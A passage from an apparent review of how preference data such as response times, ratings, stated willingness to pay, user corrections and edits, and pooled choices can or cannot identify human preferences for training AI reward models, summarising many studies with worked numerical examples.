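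Response times are most useful when one answer nearly always wins. With a threshold of 1, gaps of 5 and 10 both produce almost unanimous choices, but decisions take half as long at the larger gap. Sawarni and colleagues prove that, for rewards that are weighted sums of known features, estimation error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards when only choices are used, but polynomially when response times are added. Their method also outperformed using choices alone in synthetic and partly synthetic tests, including one with image preferences.

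Two papers use response times to identify quantities that choices alone don't determine. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) shows that a model given only a new person's choices can't always adapt to that person's rewards, and that adding response times solves this problem if the thresholds are known. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) estimates an unknown threshold from the response times, assuming that all evaluators share it. Its method recovers the average preference even when evaluators disagree and each answers only once. In tests on simulated data and on people's choices between sooner and later rewards, the method performed as well as a version that was given the threshold, while the estimate from choices alone stayed biased no matter how much data was added.

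Results for language models are less encouraging. Kaufmann and colleagues developed a method that uses only the order of each evaluator's response times, so it doesn't need the drift-diffusion model. With simulated times, it matched standard training using 61–83% of the data. With real times from MultiPref, a dataset of comparisons by 227 crowdworkers, response times were not a useful signal. The crowdworkers also had to rate the strength of each preference, judge separate qualities and justify their choices, so the recorded times covered much more than the decision. They also included reading time, which is longer for long answers regardless of quality.

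Kaufmann and colleagues had more success ranking the strength of preferences by how much the four people who judged each MultiPref pair agreed. This raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 3 percentage points. Using the evaluators' own statements that a preference was slight or clear raised it by only 0.6 points, which could have been chance. If the four evaluators share the same values, their agreement roughly estimates how often one output would win, which the Bradley–Terry model needs. A developer might therefore learn more about the gap between two outputs by repeating some questions than by timing the answers.

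## What ratings and willingness to pay add

Repeating a comparison many times can show exactly how often one answer would win, but it may not show how much the win matters. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares two improvements to a model's answers. One corrects an obvious spelling error, and the other replaces dangerous medical advice with accurate information. Nearly everyone would choose the better answer in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model gives the two improvements about the same value, even though a developer who can make only one of them needs to know which is worth more.

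### Trade-offs between prompts

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only ordinal comparisons can always find the model a developer would prefer. The proof needs two models and two prompts. Suppose model 1 gives the better answer to a medical question, and model 2 gives the better answer to a request for a poem. One developer cares more about medicine and prefers model 1, while another cares more about poetry and prefers model 2. They agree about which answer to each prompt is better, so they would label every comparison identically. A method that uses only these labels must pick the same model for both developers, so one of them will get the model they don't prefer.

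These trade-offs come up in training. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 test examples through direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. Training had traded performance on some prompts for performance on others, without any data on which prompts mattered more.

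Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, use voting theory to work out how much value a developer can lose this way. They treat a pretrained model as a set of strategies for answering, and further training as learning which strategy to use for which query. There are far more possible queries than strategies, so the model has to treat many different queries alike. In their analogy, the queries are voters and the strategies are candidates. Here is an example of the kind they describe, with invented values for how well each strategy answers three queries:

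| | Strategy A | Strategy B | Strategy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Query 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Query 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 2.3 |

If the model can't tell these queries apart and must use one strategy for all of them, C is the best choice, although it never ranks first. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count, which here gives two points for first place and one for second. A gets 4 points, C gets 3 and B gets 2, so the method picks A. A different voting rule would not solve the problem, because rankings alone don't determine the best choice. If C's values were 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, every ranking would stay the same, but A would be the best choice.

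Zhao and colleagues prove that this can happen to any pretrained model and any training method, even with unlimited, error-free comparisons. For some objective, the trained model falls short of the best achievable one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This is a worst case, so it doesn't show that developers usually lose that much.

Evaluators' mistakes don't always help. In a second theorem, each answer's chance of winning is proportional to its value. An answer worth 2 then beats an answer worth 1 two-thirds of the time, and an answer worth 200 beats one worth 100 just as often. So the win rates reveal the ratio of two values within a query but not which query has more at stake.

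Zhao and colleagues think comparisons may be especially bad at rewarding careful reasoning. Checking one's work resembles C, because it helps across many problems but looks like wasted effort on any problem the model would have solved anyway. They had a language model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, choose between two correct answers to each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions. It usually preferred the answer that never backtracked. Human evaluators might choose differently, particularly if the developer told them not to penalise backtracking.

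A few scores could prevent much of the loss. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting rule that keeps the shortfall below a fixed factor for any number of strategies. The number of scores it needs grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. Evaluators might flag especially poor answers or say how strongly they prefer one answer to another. This works only if the scores track the real value of the answers.

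### Ratings with unknown spacing

Ratings can rank answers to different prompts, which comparisons within each prompt can't do. An evaluator who gives a medical answer 3 out of 3 and a poem 2 out of 3 has ranked the medical answer higher. But the ratings don't show whether the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 2 to 3.

Suppose model P always gets 2 out of 3, while model Q gets 1 and 3 equally often. The table shows their average values under three ways of spacing the ratings:

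| Value of ratings 1, 2 and 3 | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 10 | 2 | 5.5 |
| 1, 9, 10 | 9 | 5.5 |

The three rows fit the ratings equally well, so more ratings wouldn't show which model is better on average. The developer can find out whether the spacing matters by comparing the models at each cut-off. P gets at least a 2 more often than Q, but Q gets a 3 more often, so some spacings favour P and others favour Q. A third model that got 2 and 3 equally often would match or beat P at both cut-offs, and its average would be higher than P's under any spacing.

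Even a model that wins at every cut-off may not be better on average, because each rating covers a range of quality. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, make this argument about surveys that ask people how happy they are. In one of their examples, two groups answer as follows:

| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20% | 60% | 20% |
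| Group B | 19% | 53% | 28% |

Group B looks happier at both cut-offs. Bond and Lang assume that happiness follows a normal distribution in each group, with the boundaries between the categories at 0 and 1, and calculate that B's average is 0.60 and A's is 0.50. But happiness varies more in B, and the least happy 13% of B are less happy than the least happy 13% of A. A scale that stretches the bottom end far enough would put A ahead on average and fit the survey equally well. Similarly, a model with more top ratings than another could also have worse failures, all of them rated 1.

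Without an assumption about the hidden distribution of happiness, a three-category survey can show that group A is happier on average than group B only if nobody in A chooses the bottom category, nobody in B chooses the top one, and A's share in the top category is at least as large as B's share in the middle. Bond and Lang re-examined nine well-known findings about happiness, including the effects of marriage and children, and the data never met these conditions. Assuming that happiness is normally distributed doesn't settle the ranking either, unless the two groups have exactly the same spread.

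Several economists have replied that the reversals require implausible scales. Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, found reversals impossible or implausible for almost all the variables of interest. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, reproduced more than 28,000 estimates from 73 papers. About 60% of the estimates could change direction under some increasing scale, but only about 25% could under the mild departures from equal spacing that Kaiser and Lepinteur consider plausible.

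To decide which spacings are plausible, Kaiser and Lepinteur measure how uneven a scale is, from 0 for equal steps to 1 when a single step covers the whole scale. With three ratings, this is the difference between the two steps divided by their sum, so the spacing 1, 2, 10 scores 7/9, or 0.78. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimated the unevenness of people's scale use in four ways. One compared people's ratings of their own height, from 0 to 10, with their height in centimetres. The four estimates ranged from 0.105 to 0.151.

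If evaluators use a three-point scale about as evenly as participants did in the experiments, a rating of 2 is worth between about 1.85 and 2.15. This range doesn't settle the tie between P and Q, but if Q got a 3 in 60% of cases and a 1 in the rest, its average would be 2.2, which is above that range and would put it ahead of P. The experiments were about life satisfaction, height and weight, so a developer would need to check that people rate answers in a similar way.

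Estimates of relative effect sizes are less reliable. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that the estimated trade-off between income and unemployment varied substantially even under mild departures from equal spacing between rating points. This is a problem for developers, who want ratings mainly to learn how much one improvement is worth compared with another.

*Focus on the median, not the mean* (Chen, Oparina and colleagues, 2019) proposes comparing medians, because stretching the scale can't change which of two medians is higher. But a model that gives dangerous advice one time in ten can have the same median rating as one that never does. *Happy Times* (Liu and Netzer, 2023) instead uses response times, which carry information about where people fall within a category.

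### Evaluators who use the scale differently

Suppose Nora rates two reference answers 40 and 60 out of 100, and Omar rates them 50 and 90. If they agree about the quality of both answers, Omar's numbers are twice Nora's minus 30, so his 70 means the same as her 50. But Omar may see a bigger difference in quality between the answers than Nora does. We can't tell from the ratings alone whether his preference is stronger or he just uses more of the scale. Standardising each evaluator's ratings to the same average and spread would remove differences in strength of preference along with differences in scale use.

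One solution is to ask questions that have the same correct answer for everyone. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) asked 3,358 online workers to rate their own wellbeing and things like the darkness of a circle. After allowing for random errors, they could describe each person's scale use fairly well as a shift and a stretch of the scale, as with Nora and Omar. They attribute about three-fifths of the differences in scale use to habits that people carry from one kind of question to another.

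Correcting for these habits and for random errors cut the estimated variance of wellbeing by more than half. It barely changed the estimated links between life satisfaction and characteristics such as age or income, but it did change several of the links with anxiety. A developer could use the same questions to correct for evaluators' general habits, but not for habits that appear only when evaluators judge answers.

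An older method uses *anchoring vignettes*, short descriptions of imaginary people whom respondents rate on the same scale as themselves. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) introduced the method to compare how much political influence people in different countries feel they have. According to the blog post *Anchoring Vignettes (II)*, the raw answers suggested that people had more influence in China than in Mexico. Adjusting for the vignettes reversed that ranking, because Chinese respondents were applying a lower standard.

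The method assumes that people judge the vignettes by the same standard they use for themselves, and that everyone sees a given vignette as describing the same level. *Slipping anchor?* (2011) tested these assumptions on older English people's ratings of their physical and mental functioning, and rejected both. Benjamin and colleagues add an objection from the economist Angus Deaton and others that respondents may fill in details missing from the vignettes from their own lives.

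The second assumption is even harder to defend when developers use reference answers as vignettes. Evaluators with different values may disagree about how good a reference answer is, and a correction based on their ratings of it would treat that disagreement as a difference in how they use the scale. Reference answers that differ only in the number of factual errors would be safer, but evaluators may still disagree about how much an error matters.

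### Putting a price on improvements

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking each labeller for the most they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. In their illustration, one model fixes a critical medical error worth 100, while another makes two minor improvements worth 0.2 each. The second model wins two comparisons out of three, but the first is far more valuable. They train a model so that the gaps between its scores match the stated sums. They prove that, with enough data, this method always selects the preferred model if value is proportional to money, so that $5 is worth exactly five times as much as $1.

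In a test of the idea, five labellers priced more than 25,000 pairs of answers and reported that naming a sum took roughly 6–10% longer than choosing an answer. On pairs held back from training, a model trained on the sums predicted the sums with 55.92% less squared error than one trained only on the choices. So the sums contain information that training on choices alone misses. That doesn't prove they measure importance correctly, because the test measures how well each model predicts the sums.

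The other results compare direct preference optimisation with a version that uses the sums:

| Test | Trained on choices | Trained on sums |
|---|---|---|
| Selects the model that the labeller prefers | 83.3% | 90.3% |
| Favours the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by the stated sums | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, for improvements in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, for improvements in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
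| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard test | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The first row reports the most direct test of the theorem. Labellers priced the differences between two simple models on three prompts, then said which model they preferred overall. In the 48 cases where the two training methods disagreed, the one using sums of money was right 92% of the time and the other 33%. Whitfill and Slocum expanded this version of the experiment after a promising pilot, so the gap may be somewhat overstated. The remaining rows suggest that using sums of money doesn't help a model get more comparisons right overall, but does shift its focus from style to substance.

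The labellers never had to pay the sums they stated. Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier research that found no major difference between what people say they would pay and what they do pay. If a labeller overstates every sum by 50%, the trade-offs stay the same. But if she overstates only the value of medical corrections, because a large sum seems like the responsible answer, the model will give those corrections too much weight. A developer could check for this by making some labellers pay from a small budget.

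The sums may also reflect the wrong person's preference. The theorem concerns one preference, which Whitfill and Slocum interpret as the developer's, but the labellers said what the improvements were worth to them. For example, a healthy labeller might pay very little to correct a dosage that could harm a patient.

To combine the five labellers' willingness to pay, Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's amounts by the standard deviation of that labeller's amounts. This doesn't distort comparisons within one person's answers, but it can distort comparisons between people. If one labeller's amounts are ten times another's, she may be richer, care more, or have priced more important prompts. Assigning prompts at random would make the last explanation unlikely. But if a developer sent medical prompts to doctors and poems to editors, dividing by the standard deviation would make a typical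 medical correction count as much as a typical change to a poem.

### Comparing one person's gain with another's

Suppose the company with the coding assistant must choose either the workaround or the risky rewrite as the default for both Ana and Ben. On the original scale, the workaround is worth 1 to Ana and 9 to Ben, and the rewrite is worth 5 to each, so both options total 10.

Doubling all of Ana's utilities doesn't change what she chooses from any menu or set of gambles. The sums she would pay don't change either, because the value of a dollar to her also doubles. But the totals become 11 for the workaround and 15 for the rewrite. Doubling Ben's utilities instead makes them 19 and 15. Each person's choices are the same in all three cases, so no record of choices can show whose gain is larger. The company could fix the units by assuming that everyone's choices are equally noisy, but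 it would then give more weight to whoever answered more consistently.

The company therefore needs a convention for weighing one person's gains against another's. Suppose that a full repair is worth $10 to Ana and $30 to Ben. Here are three conventions it might adopt:

| Convention | Workaround | Rewrite | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap between worst and best result counts equally for both | 1 + 9 = 10 | 5 + 5 = 10 | Either |
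| A dollar counts equally for both | 1 + 27 = 28 | 5 + 15 = 20 | Workaround |
| A dollar counts four times as much for Ana, who is poorer | 4 + 27 = 31 | 20 + 15 = 35 | Rewrite |

Choosing among these rows is a moral judgement about how much each person's gains should count, and unlike setting one option's utility to zero, it changes the decision. Dividing each labeller's sums by their standard deviation is a similar judgement, because it gives everyone's typical preference the same weight.

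Economists once hoped to avoid such judgements. According to the Happier Lives Institute, a research organisation, they came to associate utility with preferences instead of happiness, and effectively gave up measuring or comparing people's feelings. Happiness surveys revived the attempt by asking people directly. If Ana rates her satisfaction 7 and Ben rates his 5, we can conclude that Ana is more satisfied only if we assume that they use the numbers the same way. Questions about the darkness of circles can reveal differences in how they generally use numbers, but not whether a 7 for satisfaction feels the same to both.

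Sometimes the company can avoid choosing a convention. Ana and Ben both prefer a full repair to the other results, so if the assistant can guarantee one, that option has the highest total whatever positive weights the company gives them. When people disagree, the company can calculate the best default under each convention it considers defensible, and it has to choose between the conventions only if those defaults differ.

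## What corrections reveal, and what their absence leaves open

The labellers who said how much money an improvement to an answer was worth never had to pay that amount, whereas people who correct an AI system actually spend time and effort. If Carla spends two minutes rewriting the opening of an email that an assistant drafted, she must expect the new opening to be worth at least that much work.

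We can therefore model an evaluator as choosing to correct an output when the expected gain exceeds the effort. Each correction puts a lower limit on the expected gain but no upper limit, since Carla might have been willing to spend an hour. If she leaves the email alone, we can conclude that no improvement was worth the effort only if she saw any faults and could have fixed them. For example, someone who can't read Portuguese will leave a bad Portuguese translation unchanged.

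Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, use a noisy version of this rule to train robots:

probability of stepping in = Φ(gain − *c*)

In this model, a person takes over from the robot with probability Φ(gain − *c*), where the gain is the value of what the person would do minus the value of what they expect the robot to do, *c* is the effort of taking over, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With an effort of 2, the person steps in 84% of the time when the gain is 3 and 16% of the time when it is 1. The robot can then learn from the moments when nobody steps in as well as from the interventions. In a study with 10 people, this model predicted interventions better than an ordinary neural network did.

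Intervention rates alone can't distinguish a gain of 3 and an effort of 2 from a gain of 11 and an effort of 10. Korkmaz and Bıyık set the effort, *c*, by hand for each task. They infer the gains partly from how consistently people choose the same action, and this inference again relies on the softmax rule.

### Corrections as choices from a set

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options, usually made by the softmax rule. To interpret the choice, a learner needs to know the options and what behaviour each one stands for:

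| Feedback | Options | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two outputs shown | The outputs themselves |
| Demonstration | Every way of doing the task | The same |
| Push on a robot arm | Every possible push | The planned path, bent to pass through the new position |
| Rewritten output | The original and the rewrite | The same |
| Emergency stop | Stop, or do nothing | Standing still from then on, or carrying on as planned |

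In the last row, letting the robot continue is also a choice, so a robot that nobody stops gets evidence that its plan is better than standing still. Jeon and colleagues warn that when nobody lists the options, a learner may be wrong about what they were.

The analyst in the supermarket example made this mistake by assuming that the customer had considered every product in stock. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, simulated its effects on reward learning. Random mistakes about the options often did no harm, but a systematic mistake could do a lot, and in the worst cases a robot can learn the opposite of what the person wants. In one grid, a simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal. This excluded the one route that avoided lava, so the person demonstrated a long route that crossed some. The robot assumed that the person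 had considered and rejected the lava-free route, and learned a badly mistaken reward function.

A missed fault leads to the same mistake. The learner treats the fault as one the evaluator chose not to fix, when the evaluator never considered fixing it.

### Missed faults and tolerated faults

Suppose evaluators correct 30% of an assistant's drafts. Call a draft faulty if the evaluator would change it were noticing and fixing the problem effortless, and assume that evaluators correct only faulty drafts. Here are three explanations:

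| | Faulty drafts | Share noticed | Share fixed once noticed | Drafts corrected | Faulty share of uncorrected drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators catch everything | 30% | 100% | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| They miss half | 60% | 50% | 100% | 30% | 43% |
| They tolerate half | 60% | 100% | 50% | 30% | 43% |

A million more corrections of the same kind would only make the 30% estimate more precise. The true share of faulty drafts could still be anything from 30% to 100%. Training the assistant on uncorrected drafts as examples of good work is harmless in the first case, but in the others 43% of those examples are faulty. Missed faults call for better checking, while tolerated ones may only need an easier way to edit.

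Tax authorities have a similar problem because an audit record contains only the evasion the examiner found. *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and its Detection* (Feinstein, 1991) uses one equation for how much people evade and another for the fraction examiners detect, and measures how detection rates vary among examiners. A developer who assigns drafts to evaluators at random can compare them similarly. If one evaluator corrects 45% of drafts, at least 45% are faulty by that evaluator's standards, and perhaps by everyone's if they share those standards.

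A more direct solution is to have reviewers slowly and carefully list every fault in a random sample of drafts, without fixing any. Finding faults in near 30% of the drafts supports the first explanation, and finding them in near 60% rules it out. To distinguish between the other two explanations, the developer can add a one-click flag to the ordinary interface. Evaluators who tolerate faults would flag about 60% of drafts and fix half of those, while evaluators who miss faults would flag only 30%.

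Careful reviewers also miss errors. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. It adds that omissions can be especially hard to catch because the reader has to notice that something is absent.

Another option is to plant faults of a known type and count how many the evaluators correct. If they correct 50 out of 100, dividing the original 30% by 0.5 gives a fault rate of 60%. This works only if evaluators correct planted faults as often as real ones. If they correct 40% of the real ones, the true fault rate is 75%. The planted test alone doesn't separate missed faults from tolerated ones, but the flag can do that here too.

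*To Err Is Human* (2025) applied the method to an AI system that looks for mistakes in published AI papers. The system caught 60% of 90 planted mistakes, with rates ranging from 67% in mathematics to 54% in cross-references. In 60 papers, people confirmed 263 of the mistakes it reported. If real mistakes are as easy to catch as planted ones, those papers contain about 440.

Planted faults may not be representative of genuine ones. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested AI reviewers on contradictions that a language model had inserted into papers. Human raters judged that 34% of a sample of 50 did not fit the neighbouring sentences, which may make them easier to spot than genuine errors. If so, a developer who relies on such faults will overestimate how much evaluators catch and underestimate how many faults remain. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten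 psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions. Human evaluators may have different blind spots, but a test that plants only wrong statements won't measure how often they miss omissions.

The developer could also give the same drafts to two evaluators working separately. Suppose each corrects 30% of the drafts, and 15% are corrected by both. The second evaluator caught half of the faults the first caught, which suggests a catch rate of 50% and a fault rate of 60%. Ecologists estimate animal populations from repeated trapping in the same way. The method assumes that a fault caught by one evaluator is no more likely to be caught by the other. If some faults are too subtle for either evaluator, their corrections will overlap more on the obvious ones, and the estimated fault rate will be too low.

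### Physical corrections to robots

The main experiments on physical corrections are in *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), where people pushed a robot arm while it carried a cup. The robot bends its planned path in the direction of the push and treats the new path as better. It compares the two paths on each feature it tracks, such as height above the table, and changes that feature's weight in proportion to the difference. If a push brings the cup closer to the table, the robot gives more weight to being close to the table and replans the rest of the movement.

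Ten participants tried this robot and a standard one that yielded to each push and then returned to its original path. They had to make the arm keep the cup upright, carry it lower, or avoid passing over a laptop. Participants used significantly less force and spent less time pushing with the learning robot, which also followed the desired path more closely. On a seven-point scale of how well the robot understood them, they gave the learning robot 5.1 on average and the standard robot 1.7, but they didn't find the learning robot more predictable.

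Someone who pushes the robot's arm down may also tilt the cup by accident, and the robot can't tell from that push alone whether the tilt was intentional. In a second study with 12 people, Losey and colleagues compared a robot that learned from every change with one that learned about one feature at a time, using only the largest change. Learning one feature at a time gave more accurate weights when both the height and the cup's angle needed correcting. When only the height was wrong, this method did better on the angle but worse on the height.

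The researchers chose the desired path and showed it to participants beforehand. This let them measure the robot's errors exactly but made faults easy to notice, so the experiments can't show how often people miss a fault in a robot's movements.

Later work casts doubt on two assumptions behind this kind of learning. Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, argue that successive pushes are connected because people trade immediate improvement against the robot's long-term performance. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, tested when people step in and whether it helps. Eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks, over about 200,000 recorded steps. The quality of the robot's latest action was almost the same whether or not they then stepped in. Interventions came after stretches in which the robot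 had stopped making progress. The protocol had participants step in when the robot was failing or progressing too slowly, which may have encouraged this pattern.

If people wait for progress to stall, a moment without a correction is weak evidence that the robot's action at that moment was good. Corrections are also unreliable evidence, since the researchers estimate that the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52–70% of them. The effort model's lower limit therefore applies to the gain people expect, which may be larger than the gain they get.

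### Edits to text

An edited draft contains several kinds of data at once. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that a developer can treat the final text as a demonstration, pair it with the original as a comparison, or use the amount of editing as a penalty.

These uses rely on different assumptions. Imitating the final text works well if users fix everything, but it also teaches the model any faults they tolerated. The comparison requires only that the edit was an improvement. Misra and colleagues tested this with a language model playing the user. One version of the user edited summaries to satisfy all its preferences, and another applied only a random few each time. The table shows how much editing the trained assistants then needed from a user who fixed everything, relative to the length of the draft:

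| Training method | Trained on full edits | Trained on partial edits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Imitate the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Prefer the edited text to the original | 1.08 | 0.83 |
| Both | 0.21 | 0.36 |

Partial edits made imitation almost useless. Combining imitation with comparisons worked far better for summaries, but for emails it did no better than comparisons alone.

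An assistant can also reduce editing without learning what the user wants. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, had a language model describe the preference behind each edit and use the descriptions for similar documents later. The system treated little or no editing of a draft as approval of the description it had used. Over 200 rounds with a simulated user, the best versions reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. Yet the version that reduced email editing most produced a description closer to the correct preference than to the other three possibilities only 36% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

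The simulated user in this experiment checked every draft against its preferences before deciding whether to edit, but real users may skim. In a small test, three people edited drafts after the researchers told them which preference to apply. They left 60% of the system's drafts unchanged, compared with 77% when the assistant had the correct preference. This test also reveals little about what users miss or tolerate in their own work.

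### Behaviour that nobody gets to correct

People can correct only what a system does. If a coding assistant has never deleted a user's files, we can't tell from its correction log whether users would object to this or welcome the extra disk space, because the log would be the same in either case.

Economists call the general problem *sample selection*. A survey records wages only for people who have jobs, and those people may differ from everyone else in what they could earn. In the 1970s James Heckman proposed modelling both whether people work and what they earn. The method is most convincing when some variable affects whether someone works but not the wage they could get. For corrections, ease of editing can be such a variable. If the developer gives randomly chosen users a better editing tool, they may fix more faults even though their drafts are no worse.

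No such variable helps with behaviour that never occurs, because an easier editing tool can't lead users to correct a deletion that never happened. Misra and colleagues' guarantee for learning from comparisons depends on a related assumption, that the logs cover the alternatives well enough to evaluate them. This assumption is easier to satisfy for policies close to the one that produced the logs. To learn about deletion, the developer could have the assistant delete files in a test environment, or ask users to compare a session that includes a deletion with one that doesn't.

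### Effort as a yardstick

A developer can learn how much a fault matters by varying the effort it takes to fix. Suppose evaluators first flag the faults they see. The interface then tells them how long a fix will take, which the developer has chosen at random, and asks whether to go ahead. These invented results count only faults that evaluators flagged:

| Time needed | Fix a clumsy greeting | Fix a wrong date |
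|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 90% | 98% |
| 1 minute | 50% | 95% |
| 6 minutes | 5% | 50% |

When a fix takes 10 seconds, the two faults look almost equally important. But half the evaluators would spend at least a minute fixing the greeting, and half would spend at least six minutes fixing the date, so the typical evaluator values the date fix at five minutes more than the greeting fix. If every fix also causes unmeasured annoyance equivalent to half a minute of work, the true figures are 1.5 and 6.5 minutes. The difference is still five minutes, but the ratio falls from 6 to about 4.3.

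It is important to ask evaluators to flag faults before they learn how much effort a fix takes, because people who expect a slow fix may stop looking for faults. Evaluators must also give something up to spend the time. An evaluator on an hourly wage may be happy to spend six minutes correcting a greeting, whereas one paid per draft loses income by doing so. Even then, a minute may be worth more to one evaluator than to another, so adding up their minutes requires the same kind of convention as adding up their dollars.

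## What is lost when many people's answers are pooled

Knowing what share of evaluators would spend a given time fixing a greeting, and what share would spend a given time fixing a date, doesn't tell us whether the people who care most about greetings also care most about dates. Pooling answers can lose information about how each person's preferences are related, and collecting more answers of the same kind won't recover it.

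Suppose a developer is considering three styles of answer, A, B and C, and nobody makes mistakes when judging them. In a divided population, half the people rank them A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. In a mixed population, all six possible rankings are equally common.

| Question | Divided population | Mixed population |
|---|---|---|
| A or B? | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| B or C? | 50–50 | 50–50 |
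| A or C? | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| Which of the three is best? | A 50%, B 0%, C 50% | One third each |

If each person answers only one pairwise question, no number of answers can distinguish the two populations. The difference matters if the developer can let users choose between two styles. In the divided population, offering A and C gives everyone their favourite, while offering A and B gives only half of people theirs. In the mixed population, offering any two styles gives two-thirds of people their favourite.

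Asking people to pick the best of the three styles distinguishes the two populations. Together with the pairwise results, their answers also show how common each ranking is. For example, anyone who prefers B to C either likes B best or ranks the styles A, B, C, so the share with the ranking A, B, C is the share who prefer B to C minus the share who pick B as best. That is 50% − 0% = 50% in the divided population and 50% − 33% = 17% in the mixed one.

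With four options there are 24 possible rankings, and choices from pairs and triples no longer determine how common each ranking is. To work that out, the developer has to assume something about how preferences vary.

### Correlated preferences

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) studies one such assumption, the correlated probit model. In this model, each option's utility follows a normal distribution across people, and the utilities of different options can be correlated. For example, people who like one spy film may tend to like another.

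The softmax rule with one score per option can't represent such correlations. In a classic example, travellers split evenly when choosing between a blue bus and a red one, and also when choosing between two red buses run by different companies. The softmax rule therefore gives all three buses the same score and predicts that two-thirds of travellers will take a red bus when all three are running. But people who prefer the blue bus have no reason to switch because a second company runs red ones, so about half of travellers should still take the blue bus.

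Pairwise data can't identify the correlations in the probit model. The share of people who prefer one option to another depends only on the average gap in utility divided by the spread of that gap across people, so more disagreement can offset a wider gap, as noise can for a single evaluator. With three options, the model has four unknowns once we fix the zero point and the unit, but pairwise data provide only three shares. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that for three or more options, infinitely many combinations of averages and correlations fit the same pairwise data. For example, if the average utilities are all equal, every pair splits 50–50 whatever the correlations are.

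They also prove that best-of-three choices, combined with pairwise ones, identify both the averages and the correlations. Here is a sketch of the proof for three options:

1. Each pairwise share gives the ratio of a gap's average to its spread.
2. The frequencies of the rankings then give the correlations between gaps. For example, the ranking A, B, C becomes more common as the A–B and B–C gaps become more correlated.
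3. Each person's A–C gap is the sum of their A–B and B–C gaps. The three spreads therefore behave like the sides of a triangle, with angles given by the correlations. The angles determine the triangle's shape, so only the unit of measurement remains unknown.

With more than three options, any two triples that share a pair must give that pair the same spread, which puts all the triples on one scale. The proof assumes that utilities are normally distributed and vary enough for every ranking of any three options to occur.

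For *n* options and a permitted error of ε, the method of Cherapanamjeri and colleagues needs roughly *n*²/ε² rankings of three options, so doubling the number of options requires about four times as much data. They prove that this dependence on *n* and ε is close to the best possible. Rare rankings are a bigger problem, because if the rarest ranking of any three options becomes half as common, the sample size in the guarantee grows by a factor of 2²⁴, or about 17 million, though this is a worst-case bound.

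Training on best-of-three choices instead of pairwise choices helped a lot in simulation and a little on real data. Each model received a person's ranking of four options and predicted that person's choice between two others. In a simulation with equal average utilities and strong correlations, a probit model trained on best-of-three choices was right 79% of the time, while one trained on pairs did no better than chance. On real data about sushi, jokes and films, best-of-three training beat pairwise training by 1 to 5 percentage points. But it was never more than about 2 points better than the softmax rule, because some options in these datasets were more popular than others.

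Correlations matter more when choosing a menu. For a two-item sushi menu, the softmax model picked fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, which appeal to many of the same people. The best-of-three model kept ordinary tuna but picked sea urchin instead of fatty tuna. Sea urchin divides opinion, but it appeals to people who care less for tuna. With this menu, more people in the test group found their favourite.

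### Longer rankings or linked answers

A developer may also want to know which qualities different groups value. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) models each person's reward as a weighted sum of known features, such as relevance and style, with weights that vary between people. It proves that one pairwise comparison per person can't identify the distribution of weights, no matter how many people answer. If half the population has one set of weights and the other half has exactly the opposite, the answers to every comparison split 50–50, whether people's preferences are strong or weak.

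Asking each person to choose once among three options can reveal the difference. Suppose three answers score 1, 0 and −1 for half the people and −1, 0 and 1 for the rest. Under the softmax rule, 24% of people pick the middle answer. That share would be 5% if everyone's preferences were three times as strong, and 33% if nobody had a preference.

The general result comes from a 2012 theorem by the economist Jeremy Fox and colleagues. It says that one choice among three or more options from each of an unlimited number of people identifies the whole distribution of weights, under these conditions:

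- choices follow the softmax rule and rewards are weighted sums of the features;
- the features vary enough, including around zero;
- the options people see are unrelated to their weights;
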